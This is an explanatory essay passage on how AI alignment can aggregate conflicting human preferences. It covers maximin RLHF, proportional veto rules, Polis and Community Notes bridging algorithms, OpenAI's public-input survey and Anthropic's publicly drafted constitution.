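Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort people into groups by their choices, learn a separate reward model for each group, and train the language model to raise the reward of the group whose reward is lowest. They proved that when a group is small and has distinctive preferences, ordinary RLHF leaves a larger gap between the group's ideal model and the one it gets. In a test with film reviews, a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. RLHF produced positive text and ignored length. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method did better on two small language models, but text can easily be both short and positive, while groups in a moral dispute often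 want incompatible things.

Maximin also requires comparing rewards between groups, which the data do not support. Adding the same number to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst-served, so someone has to decide what counts as zero for each group. Suppose one group's rewards for answers A and B are 2 and 0, and the other's are 0 and 1. The worst-served group does best if the model gives A a third of the time. If the second group's rewards were 1 and 2 instead, they would fit its choices equally well, but the model would have to give A two thirds of the time.

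Gölz and colleagues note that sorting people into groups is hopeless if each person provides only one comparison. Maximin also ignores group size, so if the algorithm places a handful of people with unusual tastes in their own group, they can gain as much protection as half the population.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, contrast their work with group-robust training methods, such as one by Ramesh and colleagues, that minimise the largest training error of any group. A group can have a large error because its members disagree with each other, rather than because the model serves it badly. If a group splits 50 to 50 on a question, no model can bring its average log loss below 0.69, whereas the minimum for a group that splits 90 to 10 is 0.33. Training may therefore concentrate on the group with the most internal disagreement.

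**Population-proportional training.** Kim and colleagues object that most methods for protecting groups need group labels, which developers often lack. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same answer first, and require the model to give each answer with a probability of at least a fixed fraction of its group's share of the population. They have to infer the shares from the comparisons. A person who ranks an answer first prefers it to every other, so the group's share can't exceed the answer's lowest win rate. For the five people and their colours, this caps red's share at 40%, blue's at 60% and green's at 0%. These caps add up to 100%, as the shares must, so each share equals its cap.

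Pairwise comparisons are usually consistent with more than one distribution of first choices. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and nobody ranks B first. If half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but half the population ranks B first. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of possible first-choice shares and choose each answer's probability to suit that range. Their method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and a setting lets developers move from proportional results towards the majority's winner.

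The guarantee covers only first choices, so it does not protect an answer that everyone ranks a close second. Proportionality also means two people who ask the same moral question may get opposite answers by chance, as with the random dictator for self-driving cars.

**Groupwise learning.** In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues published a method that lets a model answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, and each gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means the group does almost as well as it would under its best single mix of answers.

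They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, turning each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training. They then measured distortion for the whole population and for groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with groupwise learning and 1.28 with Nash learning, which trains on everyone's pooled preferences. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse for that group than no training. In a second test, an AI model played different people and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The corresponding figures were 1.07 for groupwise learning and 1.36 for Nash learning.

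This is the clearest evidence so far that pooling can harm subgroups and that group information can prevent it. But the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, and a minority that is not among those groups has no guarantee of its own. Coffee is also an easy case, because one person's choice of coffee doesn't make anyone else worse off.

Developers can also use disagreement as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, using data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness dropped only from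 68% to 66%. This works well when the low scores come from people checking for harm, but like a very high p, it gives the same influence to anyone else with extreme objections.

### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

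The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' views than the document alone would have. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show who disagrees. It could mean that everybody rejects a fifth of the rankings, or that a fifth of the people reject nearly all of them.

Researchers and a language model turned the differences into proposed changes. The participants only gave advice, and OpenAI's internal review adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Its reviewers had a reason not to defer to the survey, since people who judge one answer at a time may overlook risks such as large-scale political manipulation.

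OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them to future research. It released more of the data in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Participants rated six ready-made criteria per prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

The data set comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it includes both a request to leave out religious commentary and a request to explain the Islamic context. CoVal-core keeps at most four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another, and for this question none of them mentions religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

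Even the core version favours one side on some contested questions. When a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one core criterion is that the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Another is that it should keep a neutral tone and give no personal opinions. European countries differ widely over same-sex parents, so another group of participants might well have produced a different list.

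CoVal-full also does more than record everyone's views, because its scoring rule has to weigh the criteria. Each criterion that an answer meets counts for its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average therefore counts for 10. So does a criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10, since nobody else saw it or could object. A lone participant can thus have a large effect on the score. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight rate it at −10, it counts for nothing, so the score doesn't reflect their dispute.

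In a follow-up study with 982 participants and 140 prompts, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time under either version. The two versions agreed on about 90% of comparisons between answers. This agreement may understate the effect of dropping the conflicting criteria, because all the answers in the test were the original participants' top-ranked answer or rewrites of it, and answers that mainly appealed to dissenters were unlikely to be among them. The researchers also combined participants' rankings by averaging each answer's position, which is another form of Borda count.

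Hitzig and colleagues say that no single way of combining these preferences is correct, and they recommend using the scores for diagnosis rather than as a training target. Publishing the conflicting criteria also lets outsiders try other rules on them, as researchers have since done with vetoes.

### Several views, or one default

A model might avoid favouring one set of preferences by expressing more than one view. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways to do this. An "Overton" model presents a range of views in one answer. A "steerable" model adopts the values a user asks for. A "distributional" model gives each answer about as often as people in a population do. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses these three categories to test its own method.

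Zheng and colleagues select the six values most relevant to a question from a pool of 31, adjust the model's internal activity to produce a comment from the standpoint of each, and combine the comments. On health questions, this raised the share of relevant values covered by an answer from 27% to 39% for ChatGPT and from 21% to 36% for an older open model, LLaMA2-7B. Although the answers were meant to present the range of views, no method they compared covered even 45% of the relevant values with any of the seven models. Their steerable version reflected the requested values in only 37% of cases on a general test with another older model. Newer models may do better, but whoever built the test would still decide which values count as relevant.

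Presenting several views suits questions such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, for which the CoVal participants wanted both pros and cons. Someone still has to decide which views to include, because including every view gives a fringe opinion the same space as a common one, while including only common views leaves out small minorities again.

Adapting to each user goes further, because people with opposite values can each get an answer they endorse. OpenAI offers some personalisation and suggests that future work could define several defaults based on different value systems. But many people never change a setting, so they will get the default the developer chose.

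Personalisation is least suitable when the answer affects people outside the conversation. In one CoVal prompt, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. A model that adapted fully to its user's values would help him discriminate against women who have no part in the conversation. Under the core criteria, the model should instead warn him about the law and challenge the stereotype. Such a limit has to apply to every user, including those who reject it, so a developer who personalises everything else still needs a single rule for setting the limits.

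## Can a minority be protected without letting a few outliers decide?

A population can set limits on what a machine may do by agreeing on which options to exclude, without agreeing on which is best. Vetoes are therefore a natural tool. If larger groups could veto more options, regardless of how far their views lie from everyone else's, a sizeable minority could block what it finds intolerable, while a lone outlier could block little or nothing.

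### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

Moulin proposed such a rule, the proportional veto core, in 1981. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) motivates it with an example of 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank the options A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. A majority vote selects A, the last choice of forty people. That may be fine for electing a president, but if the options are ways to settle an armed conflict, A is unlikely to stop the violence.

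Under Moulin's rule, a group of s people out of n can exclude

⌈ms/n⌉ − 1

of m options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is the largest whole number below the group's proportional share. The forty people's share of three options is 1.2, so they can exclude one, and they exclude A. Everyone prefers B to C, so C goes too and B wins. If only 33 people ranked A last, their share would be 0.99 and they could exclude nothing. The other 67 could then exclude both B and C, and A would win.

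The core is the set of options that no group can exclude. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option, and that no rule can give groups more than their proportional share without sometimes leaving the core empty. The first result is easiest to see when there is one more option than people. Each person in turn strikes out the remaining option they like least, and one option survives. A group of k people can exclude k options in this case, so to exclude the survivor they would all have to prefer the same m − k options to it. But each member also struck out a different option that they liked less than the survivor. The k struck options, the m − k preferred options and the survivor would make m + 1 options, but there are only m.

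When voters strike options in turn, the result can depend on the order. According to *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), an option is in the core exactly when some order of vetoes makes it win. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid this dependence on order by letting all voters "eat" their lowest-ranked remaining option at the same time and speed until one option is left. A rule for choosing from the core is often necessary because the core can be large. If rankings are random and voters far outnumber options, it contains half the options on average.

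The veto core can also be calculated for the scale from −1 to 1, if every point is an option and people prefer points closer to their own judgement. In the group of ten with seven answers of 0.6, two of 0.4 and one of −1, the core runs from 0.3 to 0.6. The objector alone can exclude only the top tenth of the scale, and an answer of −0.5 would have had the same effect. If six people answer 0.6, three answer −0.4 and one answers −1, the four opponents can exclude everything above 0.2 and the other six everything below it, which leaves only 0.2. Unlike the median and the midrange, the core moves as opposition grows.

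The lone supporter of beating children also loses his influence. He had pulled the midrange to 0.05 despite 99 opponents, but the core in that group runs only from −0.90 to −0.89.

### Why objectors have to agree

A group can exclude an option only if its members all prefer the same alternatives. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows that without this requirement, voters can exclude every option. In its example, one person ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each excludes their own last choice. Together they would also exclude B, since each prefers something to it, and nothing would be left. With the requirement, B remains, because one person prefers A to it and the other prefers C.

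The drawback is that people who reject the same option for different reasons cannot combine their vetoes. Suppose ten friends choose among eleven restaurants, and each refuses to eat at a different one of the first ten. Nobody finds the eleventh acceptable, but everyone ranks it just above the one they refuse. Each friend can exclude one restaurant, so together they exclude the first ten, even though nine people accept each of those, and the core contains only the eleventh.

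Lone objectors have this power only because there are more restaurants than friends. When there are at least as many people as options, one person's proportional share is at most one option, which is too little for a veto. With four options, a group must make up more than a quarter of the population to exclude any of them.

### Collective consent

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask people which options they find acceptable as well as how they rank them. Their rules return every option that society can consent to, which may be all of them or none, and leave the final choice to a later step. They give three reasons for excluding an option:

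- **Insufficient support:** too few people accept it.
- **Harm to a minority:** it comes at a disproportionate cost to a group with shared objections.
- **A better alternative:** another option is clearly superior, for instance because everyone accepts it.

A threshold, such as acceptance by at least half the population, excludes options with too little support. Dong and colleagues proved that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others, treat all people alike, treat identical options alike, and never penalise an option for gaining acceptance. But a threshold of one half ignores any minority, even a united one.

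The disapproval veto core adapts Moulin's rule to protect minorities, but lets people help exclude an option only if they reject it. This stops them from vetoing an acceptable option just because they like others better. A group of s people out of n can exclude an option if they all reject it and all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, where that set contains more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options. The eleventh restaurant still isn't excluded, because the friends disagree about the alternatives.

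Dong and colleagues favour the approval-weighted veto core, which divides the group's size, s, by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the whole population, n. If everyone outside the group accepts the option, the group can block a share s/(n − s) of the options. The table compares this rule with the proportional veto and with one that doubles everyone's power.

| Objectors in 100 | Proportional | Approval-weighted | Doubled |
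|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01% | 2% |
| 20 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Twenty objectors can therefore block 25% of the options instead of 20%. They gain more if other people reject an option for their own reasons. If 30 of the remaining 80 do so, only 50 people accept it, and the twenty can exclude it if it is among their worst 40% of options (20/50). If more than half the population rejects an option, the fraction exceeds 1 and the option is always excluded. Doubling everyone's power would also let a majority exclude any option, but it would double the power of the smallest groups too.

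Weighting by approval also prevents new objectors from bringing back an excluded answer. Suppose 26 out of 100 people reject one of four answers and rank it last. The disapproval veto core excludes that answer because they make up more than a quarter of the population. If five more people join who also reject the answer but rank another one even lower, the original 26 become less than a quarter, and the answer is no longer excluded even though 31 people now reject it. The approval-weighted rule avoids this because newcomers who reject an answer do not add to the number who accept it.

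A lone objector in 100 gains almost nothing from the weighting, and with four options still cannot exclude an answer that the other 99 accept. They could if there were 100 options, because 1/99 is slightly more than one option's share of 1/100. In the restaurant example, the approval-weighted rule excludes all eleven options and returns nothing.

Dong and colleagues' method for handling better alternatives gives lone objectors even more power. It compares options in pairs. A person counts in favour of an option if they accept it and reject the other, or if they reject both but prefer it. An option remains if it wins or ties against every other option, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If all 100 people accept answer X and 99 accept answer Y, this filter removes Y because of one person, even if the 99 find Y far more useful. That seems right if Y would seriously harm that person,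 but the filter would also remove Y if they rejected it out of mild dislike.

### How often the simpler rules fail

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including CoVal's rankings of AI answers and a model of 137 countries' preferences from the Moral Machine survey. They describe a veto as a budget that each person can use to exclude options. They checked whether each rule accepted options that a group could have excluded with less than its standard budget, and whether it accepted options that most people rejected.

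| Data | Cases | Majority threshold: accepted an option that a minority could block | Disapproval veto core: accepted an option that most people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated voters | 600 | 115 | 347 |

The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake in any case, as Dong and colleagues' proof guarantees. The results are more useful for showing how often the simpler rules fail. In a typical kidney case, the disapproval veto core accepted at least one patient profile that only about 8% of people accepted.

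These rates depend on how the researchers decided what people accept. The CoVal participants could flag any of four answers as unacceptable, and every answer they did not flag counted as accepted, even if they had no view on it. In the kidney data, 100 imaginary patients were scored according to each of 301 people's priorities, and a person counted as accepting every patient with a score above zero. A low score means the person would rather give the kidney to another patient, which is a much weaker objection than finding the choice intolerable.

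The voters in the Moral Machine test were countries, and country averages hide most dissent, so its result of zero is not evidence that a majority threshold protects minorities of people. CoVal is the best of these tests for AI, and in it a majority threshold failed to protect a minority in about one case in six.

The approval-weighted rule also has a gap. In 175 of the CoVal cases, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone, yet in 132 of these the rule also accepted an answer that somebody had rejected. Adding the filter for better alternatives prevents this, but it lets one person's flag remove an answer.

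### Who writes the list of options?

A veto over a fifth of the options gives a minority little protection if it objects to most of them. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) study this problem for statements written by language models, where the possible options are practically unlimited. In one of their examples, a model produces 99 neutral summaries of a debate and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insult best, a majority rule that treats the near-identical summaries as one option will select the insult. Under the veto core, any minority larger than 1% can exclude it by ranking it last.

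The protection disappears if the list contains too many insults. Suppose the model writes 60 insulting statements and 40 neutral ones. Twenty people out of 100 can then exclude only 19 of the insults, while 51 people who enjoy the insults can exclude all the neutral statements. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must broadly agree on where the options come from. They suggest, for example, picking people at random and having a model write a statement from each person's perspective. That stops an organiser from padding the list, but if a majority wants to insult a minority, most of the statements would reflect that majority's views.

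The method for unlimited options is to draw a sample of statements, then repeatedly pick a random person to strike out their least favourite until one is left. The sample size depends on the desired precision, not the size of the population. To guarantee with 95% confidence that no group exceeds the share needed for a veto by more than 10 percentage points, the formula requires about 10,800 statements. Nobody could read that many, so in practice a model would have to predict people's choices.

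Much smaller samples worked well in simulations with 100 artificial voters and 100 statements per topic, where each rule was given only 20 of each. On abortion, the strongest objecting group exceeded what it needed for a veto by an average of 0.1 percentage points under the "eating" rule, 0.8 under the Borda count, 8.7 when the statement with the most first choices won, and 6.1 when the statement was chosen at random. Chooi and colleagues also asked a language model to write common-ground statements. It did well with mixed populations, but when all the voters were conservative and the model was given only the topic, the average excess on abortion rose to 28 points, compared with 18 for a random statement. A language model produced both the statements and the votes, so these results are better evidence about the rules than about real disagreement over abortion.

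### Room for more than one opinion

When the output can have several parts, such as a report that lists different views, a minority may not need a veto because one part can represent its view. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz and colleagues, 2014) defines a minimum standard for choosing k options for n people. If at least n/k people all approve of some option, the selection must include something that at least one of them approves of. If five statements are chosen for 100 people, any 20 who approve of the same statement qualify. As with the veto core, a group must be large enough and its members must agree.

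This standard can still give a distorted picture. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) describes a group of ten in which nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. A report with one statement for each side meets the standard but gives both sides equal space. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns each statement a number of people proportional to its length, so the majority's opinion would get nine tenths of the report.

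In the earlier *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed the balanced standard for statements of any length and used a language model to meet it. Their procedure looks for the statement and group of n/k people that make the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those people aside and repeats the search with everyone else. The proof that this works assumes that the model finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly, an assumption the model does not meet.

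In a trial on abortion policy, researchers surveyed 100 Americans and produced five statements. Three clearly favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of hardship. The researchers then assigned a new sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each, to maximise the average rating. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". When a language model wrote five statements directly, without the procedure, the figures were 78 and three.

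Fish and colleagues also looked for groups that the list had left out. The largest they found was five people who would have been better represented by a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in every case. A group needed 20 members to have a claim to a statement, so the list met the standard, though the test covered only the five statements on the rival list. A list can therefore meet the standard and still leave out a clear position shared by five people in a hundred.

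Representation also does not let a group keep other people's views out. If 20 of 100 people agree on a statement that insults the other 80, they have a claim to include it. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends Moulin's veto to selections of several options, so that a group can keep a certain number of the options it dislikes off the list. However, *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) shows that two versions of proportional representation can conflict when the output is a ranked list. There is also little practical experience to draw on, because work on representative lists of ideas has been almost entirely academic, according to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026).

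### Tactical vetoes

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly. Under a veto rule, voters gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they object, because only rankings and acceptance count, but they can gain by misreporting their rankings. Suppose Ann ranks three options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, A, C, and Ann strikes first. If she honestly strikes out C, Ben strikes out A and B wins. If she strikes out B instead, Ben has to strike out C, which they both rank last, and A wins. Ianovski and Kondratev report that voters who are equally good at such tactics can be expected to reach the same result as honest ones, but this offers little reassurance if one side is better organised.

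The approval-weighted rule also rewards false rejections. Suppose 18 people out of 100 reject one of four answers and rank it last, while the other 82 accept it. The 18 equal only 22% of the 82, which is short of the required quarter. If 11 of the 82 pretend to find the answer unacceptable because they prefer another, the 18 equal 25.4% of the remaining 71 and can exclude it.

### Inaction and other people's rights

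Vetoes favour inaction when the default, if every proposal fails, is to do nothing. If a chatbot refuses whenever no answer survives, people who want it to refuse only have to get every answer excluded. Moulin's original rule partly avoids this problem, because it always leaves at least one option and can treat the status quo as an option like any other. Dennis Mueller's voting by veto, a 1978 forerunner, listed the status quo alongside one proposal from each voter, so any voter could veto it. A developer could likewise list refusal among the possible answers and let people veto it. The approval-weighted rule can still exclude every option, and someone then has to decide what the chatbot does.

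A veto also protects any group that is large and united enough, whatever it objects to. Suppose 100 people consider four policies on parenting by same-sex couples, ranging from equal rights to a complete ban. Thirty people rank equal rights last, which is enough to exclude that policy under either veto core. The other seventy exclude the ban. The result is a partial restriction that applies only to same-sex couples.

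If five of the 100 people are in such couples and everyone else accepts the ban, the five cannot exclude it, even though they have the most at stake. Excluding it takes more than 20 people under the approval-weighted rule and more than 25 under the disapproval veto core. Adding more policies to the list would not necessarily help the five, since they could still exclude only about a twentieth of it.

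An official could prevent both results by removing options that violate basic rights before anyone casts a veto, and by not allowing vetoes against options that merely give other people those rights. A list of rights like Christiano's would then largely settle disputes of this kind. Proportional vetoes are better suited to other questions, such as budgets, shared spaces or the tone of a chatbot's answers, where the people who object are usually the ones who would be worse off.

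## Can a consensus rest on agreement across opposed groups?

A veto lets a group block proposals it objects to, but it gives nobody a reason to propose something other groups would welcome. "Bridging" rules are meant to provide that reason by ranking statements higher when people who usually disagree with each other support them.

Two earlier arguments favour rules that rank statements by their support across opposed groups. A persistent minority is harder to ignore when a statement needs its support to rank high. Agreement between opponents is also better evidence that a judgement is right than agreement between allies. Condorcet's jury theorem does not hold when voters make the same mistakes, and opponents probably share fewer mistakes than allies do. They may still share some, as whole populations have in the past.

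### Multiplying agreement across groups

The best-known bridging rule comes from Polis, open-source software that governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used to consult the public. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The software then groups people who vote alike.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis scores a statement. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees, by computing

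(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2).

It then multiplies the estimates for all groups. The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. The table leaves out these additions and shows two statements in a population with groups of 80 and 20 people.

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
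| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Statement A has more supporters, but B has the higher product. With the added numbers, and if everyone votes, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.41.

The rule multiplies like the Nash product, but it ignores group size. If each group's agreement were raised to the power of its share of the population, A would win narrowly, by 0.67 to 0.65. The small group's influence therefore comes from weighting groups equally, just as small countries gained from equal weights in the European survey. Four more supporters of A in the small group would double A's product to 0.36, while four more in the large group would raise it only to 0.19.

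A small group can also nearly veto a statement. If all 80 people in the large group agreed with a statement and all 20 in the small group disagreed, its score would be 0.04. The Computational Democracy Project wants this effect as protection against the "tyranny of the majority". Under the proportional veto, by contrast, a group's power to block grows with its size.

Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, instead scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two platforms measure evenness of support differently. Suppose 60 people support a statement in a population with groups of 70 and 30. Remesh's score is highest when 60% of each group agrees. The Polis product is then 0.36, but it would rise to 0.43 if the supporters were 30 people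 from each group, which is everyone in the small group and only 43% of the large one. So the product can rank a statement that most of the majority does not support above one with just as many supporters and equal approval rates in both groups.

### Who draws the groups?

The product of the groups' support rates depends on how the groups are divided. Suppose that 90% of a large group and 40% of a small one support statement C, while 60% and 70% support statement D. D wins by 0.42 to 0.36. If the software splits the large group into two halves that support the statements at the same rates, C wins by 0.32 to 0.25. Nobody has changed their vote, but the large group's support rate is now counted twice.

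Merging groups can hide a minority's disagreement. Suppose there are groups of 50, 40 and 10 people, and 80% of the first group, all of the second and none of the third support a statement. The product of these shares is 0. If the software puts the ten people in with the forty, 80% of the merged group supports the statement and the product becomes 0.64. The statement now beats a rival that 75% of every group supports, which scores 0.56. With three separate groups, the rival would have won by 0.42 to 0.

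These cases matter because Polis reports only two to five groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The software builds each new grouping on the previous one, and Gelauff found that the final groups cannot be reproduced from the votes alone. Yet reports and news stories often present the number of groups as a finding about the public. Gelauff recommends that organisers analyse the votes again after a conversation closes and state their own priorities. That would make the choice of grouping visible, but it would also let an organiser try several groupings and publish the most convenient one.

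Blair and colleagues tested the product on data collected from 2,836 voters during the 2007 French presidential election, listing every candidate each voter approved of. The centrist François Bayrou had the approval of 47% of these voters, spread widely across the political spectrum, but the Polis method ranked him 11th out of 12. The candidate it ranked first had lower approval and supporters who were more alike.

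The groups are also hard to find when people vote on few statements. In a typical Polis data set, participants cast only about 15% of the possible votes. Blair and colleagues hid most of the votes in the complete French data, in the way Polis would, and compared the resulting rankings with the originals. At low voting rates, the two rankings were negatively correlated, so candidates who ranked high in the originals tended to rank low in the new ones. The researchers grouped voters once at the end, whereas Polis updates the groups as people vote, so Polis itself may behave somewhat differently.

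Their own method avoids choosing one set of groups. To score a statement, it divides people into those who agree and those who disagree with each of the other statements in turn, checks how well the scored statement does on both sides, and averages the results over all these divisions. One version uses the lower of the two sides' approval rates. Another gives a statement a higher score when its supporters disagree with one another about other statements. Bayrou came first under both, and the rankings stayed much more stable when votes were missing.

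The average reduces the influence of small groups. Suppose ten people in 100 reject a statement that everybody else accepts, and only one of 50 other statements separates these ten from the rest. If the other 49 divide the ten evenly between the two sides, the statement scores 0.88 in the version based on the less favourable side. The ten no longer depend on an algorithm to recognise them as a group, but they also lose the ability to block a statement. People can also change the score by adding statements, because a topic with many statements produces many of the divisions. Blair and colleagues expect contested topics to attract more statements, which is reasonable unless somebody floods the list on purpose.

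Any bridging rule that infers groups from votes can reward people for pretending to belong to the other side. In the example with groups of 80 and 20, five supporters of A from the large group could copy the small group's votes on everything else. If the software then placed them in the small group, nine of its 25 members would support A, and the product of A's support rates in the two groups would rise from 0.18 to 0.32. The five would have to vote against their own views on other statements, which is a drawback if those statements matter to them.

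A better score might also leave people no better represented. There is little evidence on this, but Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which participants from a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by the one from Polis.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, replaces groups with a scale. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. As *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains, the system predicts how rater u will rate note n as

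μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The last term represents viewpoint. The system gives every rater a position, fᵤ, and every note a position, fₙ, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after the model has accounted for viewpoint and generosity. X uses iₙ to decide whether to show the note.

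The system estimates all these values together from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes between those thresholds are labelled "needs more ratings". The estimation penalises large values of iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as large positions, so it tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint before attributing them to a note's general helpfulness.

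A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.3 for everyone, that "helpful" counts as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0, and that 80 raters are at position 1 and 20 at −1. Without the penalties, the formula gives these results:

| Note | Helpful, side of 80 | Helpful, side of 20 | Helpful, everyone | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shared | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
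| Mixed | 100% | 40% | 88% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The partisan and shared notes are equally popular, but only the shared one qualifies. The mixed note just reaches the threshold, although 60% of the smaller side rejects it. In this simple case, iₙ depends on the midpoint between the two sides' ratings, regardless of how many raters each side has. Strong support on one side can therefore partly make up for weak support on the other, more easily than if the two sides' ratings were multiplied.

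Outsiders can check how X applies the rule, because the code is public. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the official status of 99.7% of notes. This shows that the system follows its published formula, but not that the formula selects the right notes. An accurate note that one side refuses to call helpful stays hidden. The label "needs more ratings" can then be misleading, because the partisan note in the table, for example, would remain at 0.2 however many more people rated it the same way. The absence of a note on a divisive post is therefore not a sign that the post is accurate.

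The scale can also hide a minority, because it has only one dimension. The 20% on each side who rejected the shared note might all belong to one religious community. A one-dimensional model would treat that community's unanimous rejection as scattered disagreement and publish the note. X says it uses one dimension to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones) and expects to add more as the data grow. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the model with two dimensions to test whether one is enough. Adding dimensions would reveal more minorities, but each note would then need support from more groups.

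### A constitution drafted by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into technology, used Polis to write principles for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

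The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, the researchers had 275 statements, including 21 they had written to start the conversation. The average participant cast about 38 votes, enough to cover 14% of the final list. Blair and colleagues found the Polis method unreliable in that range.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement included scored 0.723. Since no group's agreement can exceed 100%, that score requires at least about 72% support in both groups, or 85% in each if they agreed with the statement equally.

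After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. It was also more willing to give evidence-based answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model declined to take a view. On political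 survey questions, the model with the public constitution refused to give an opinion more often.

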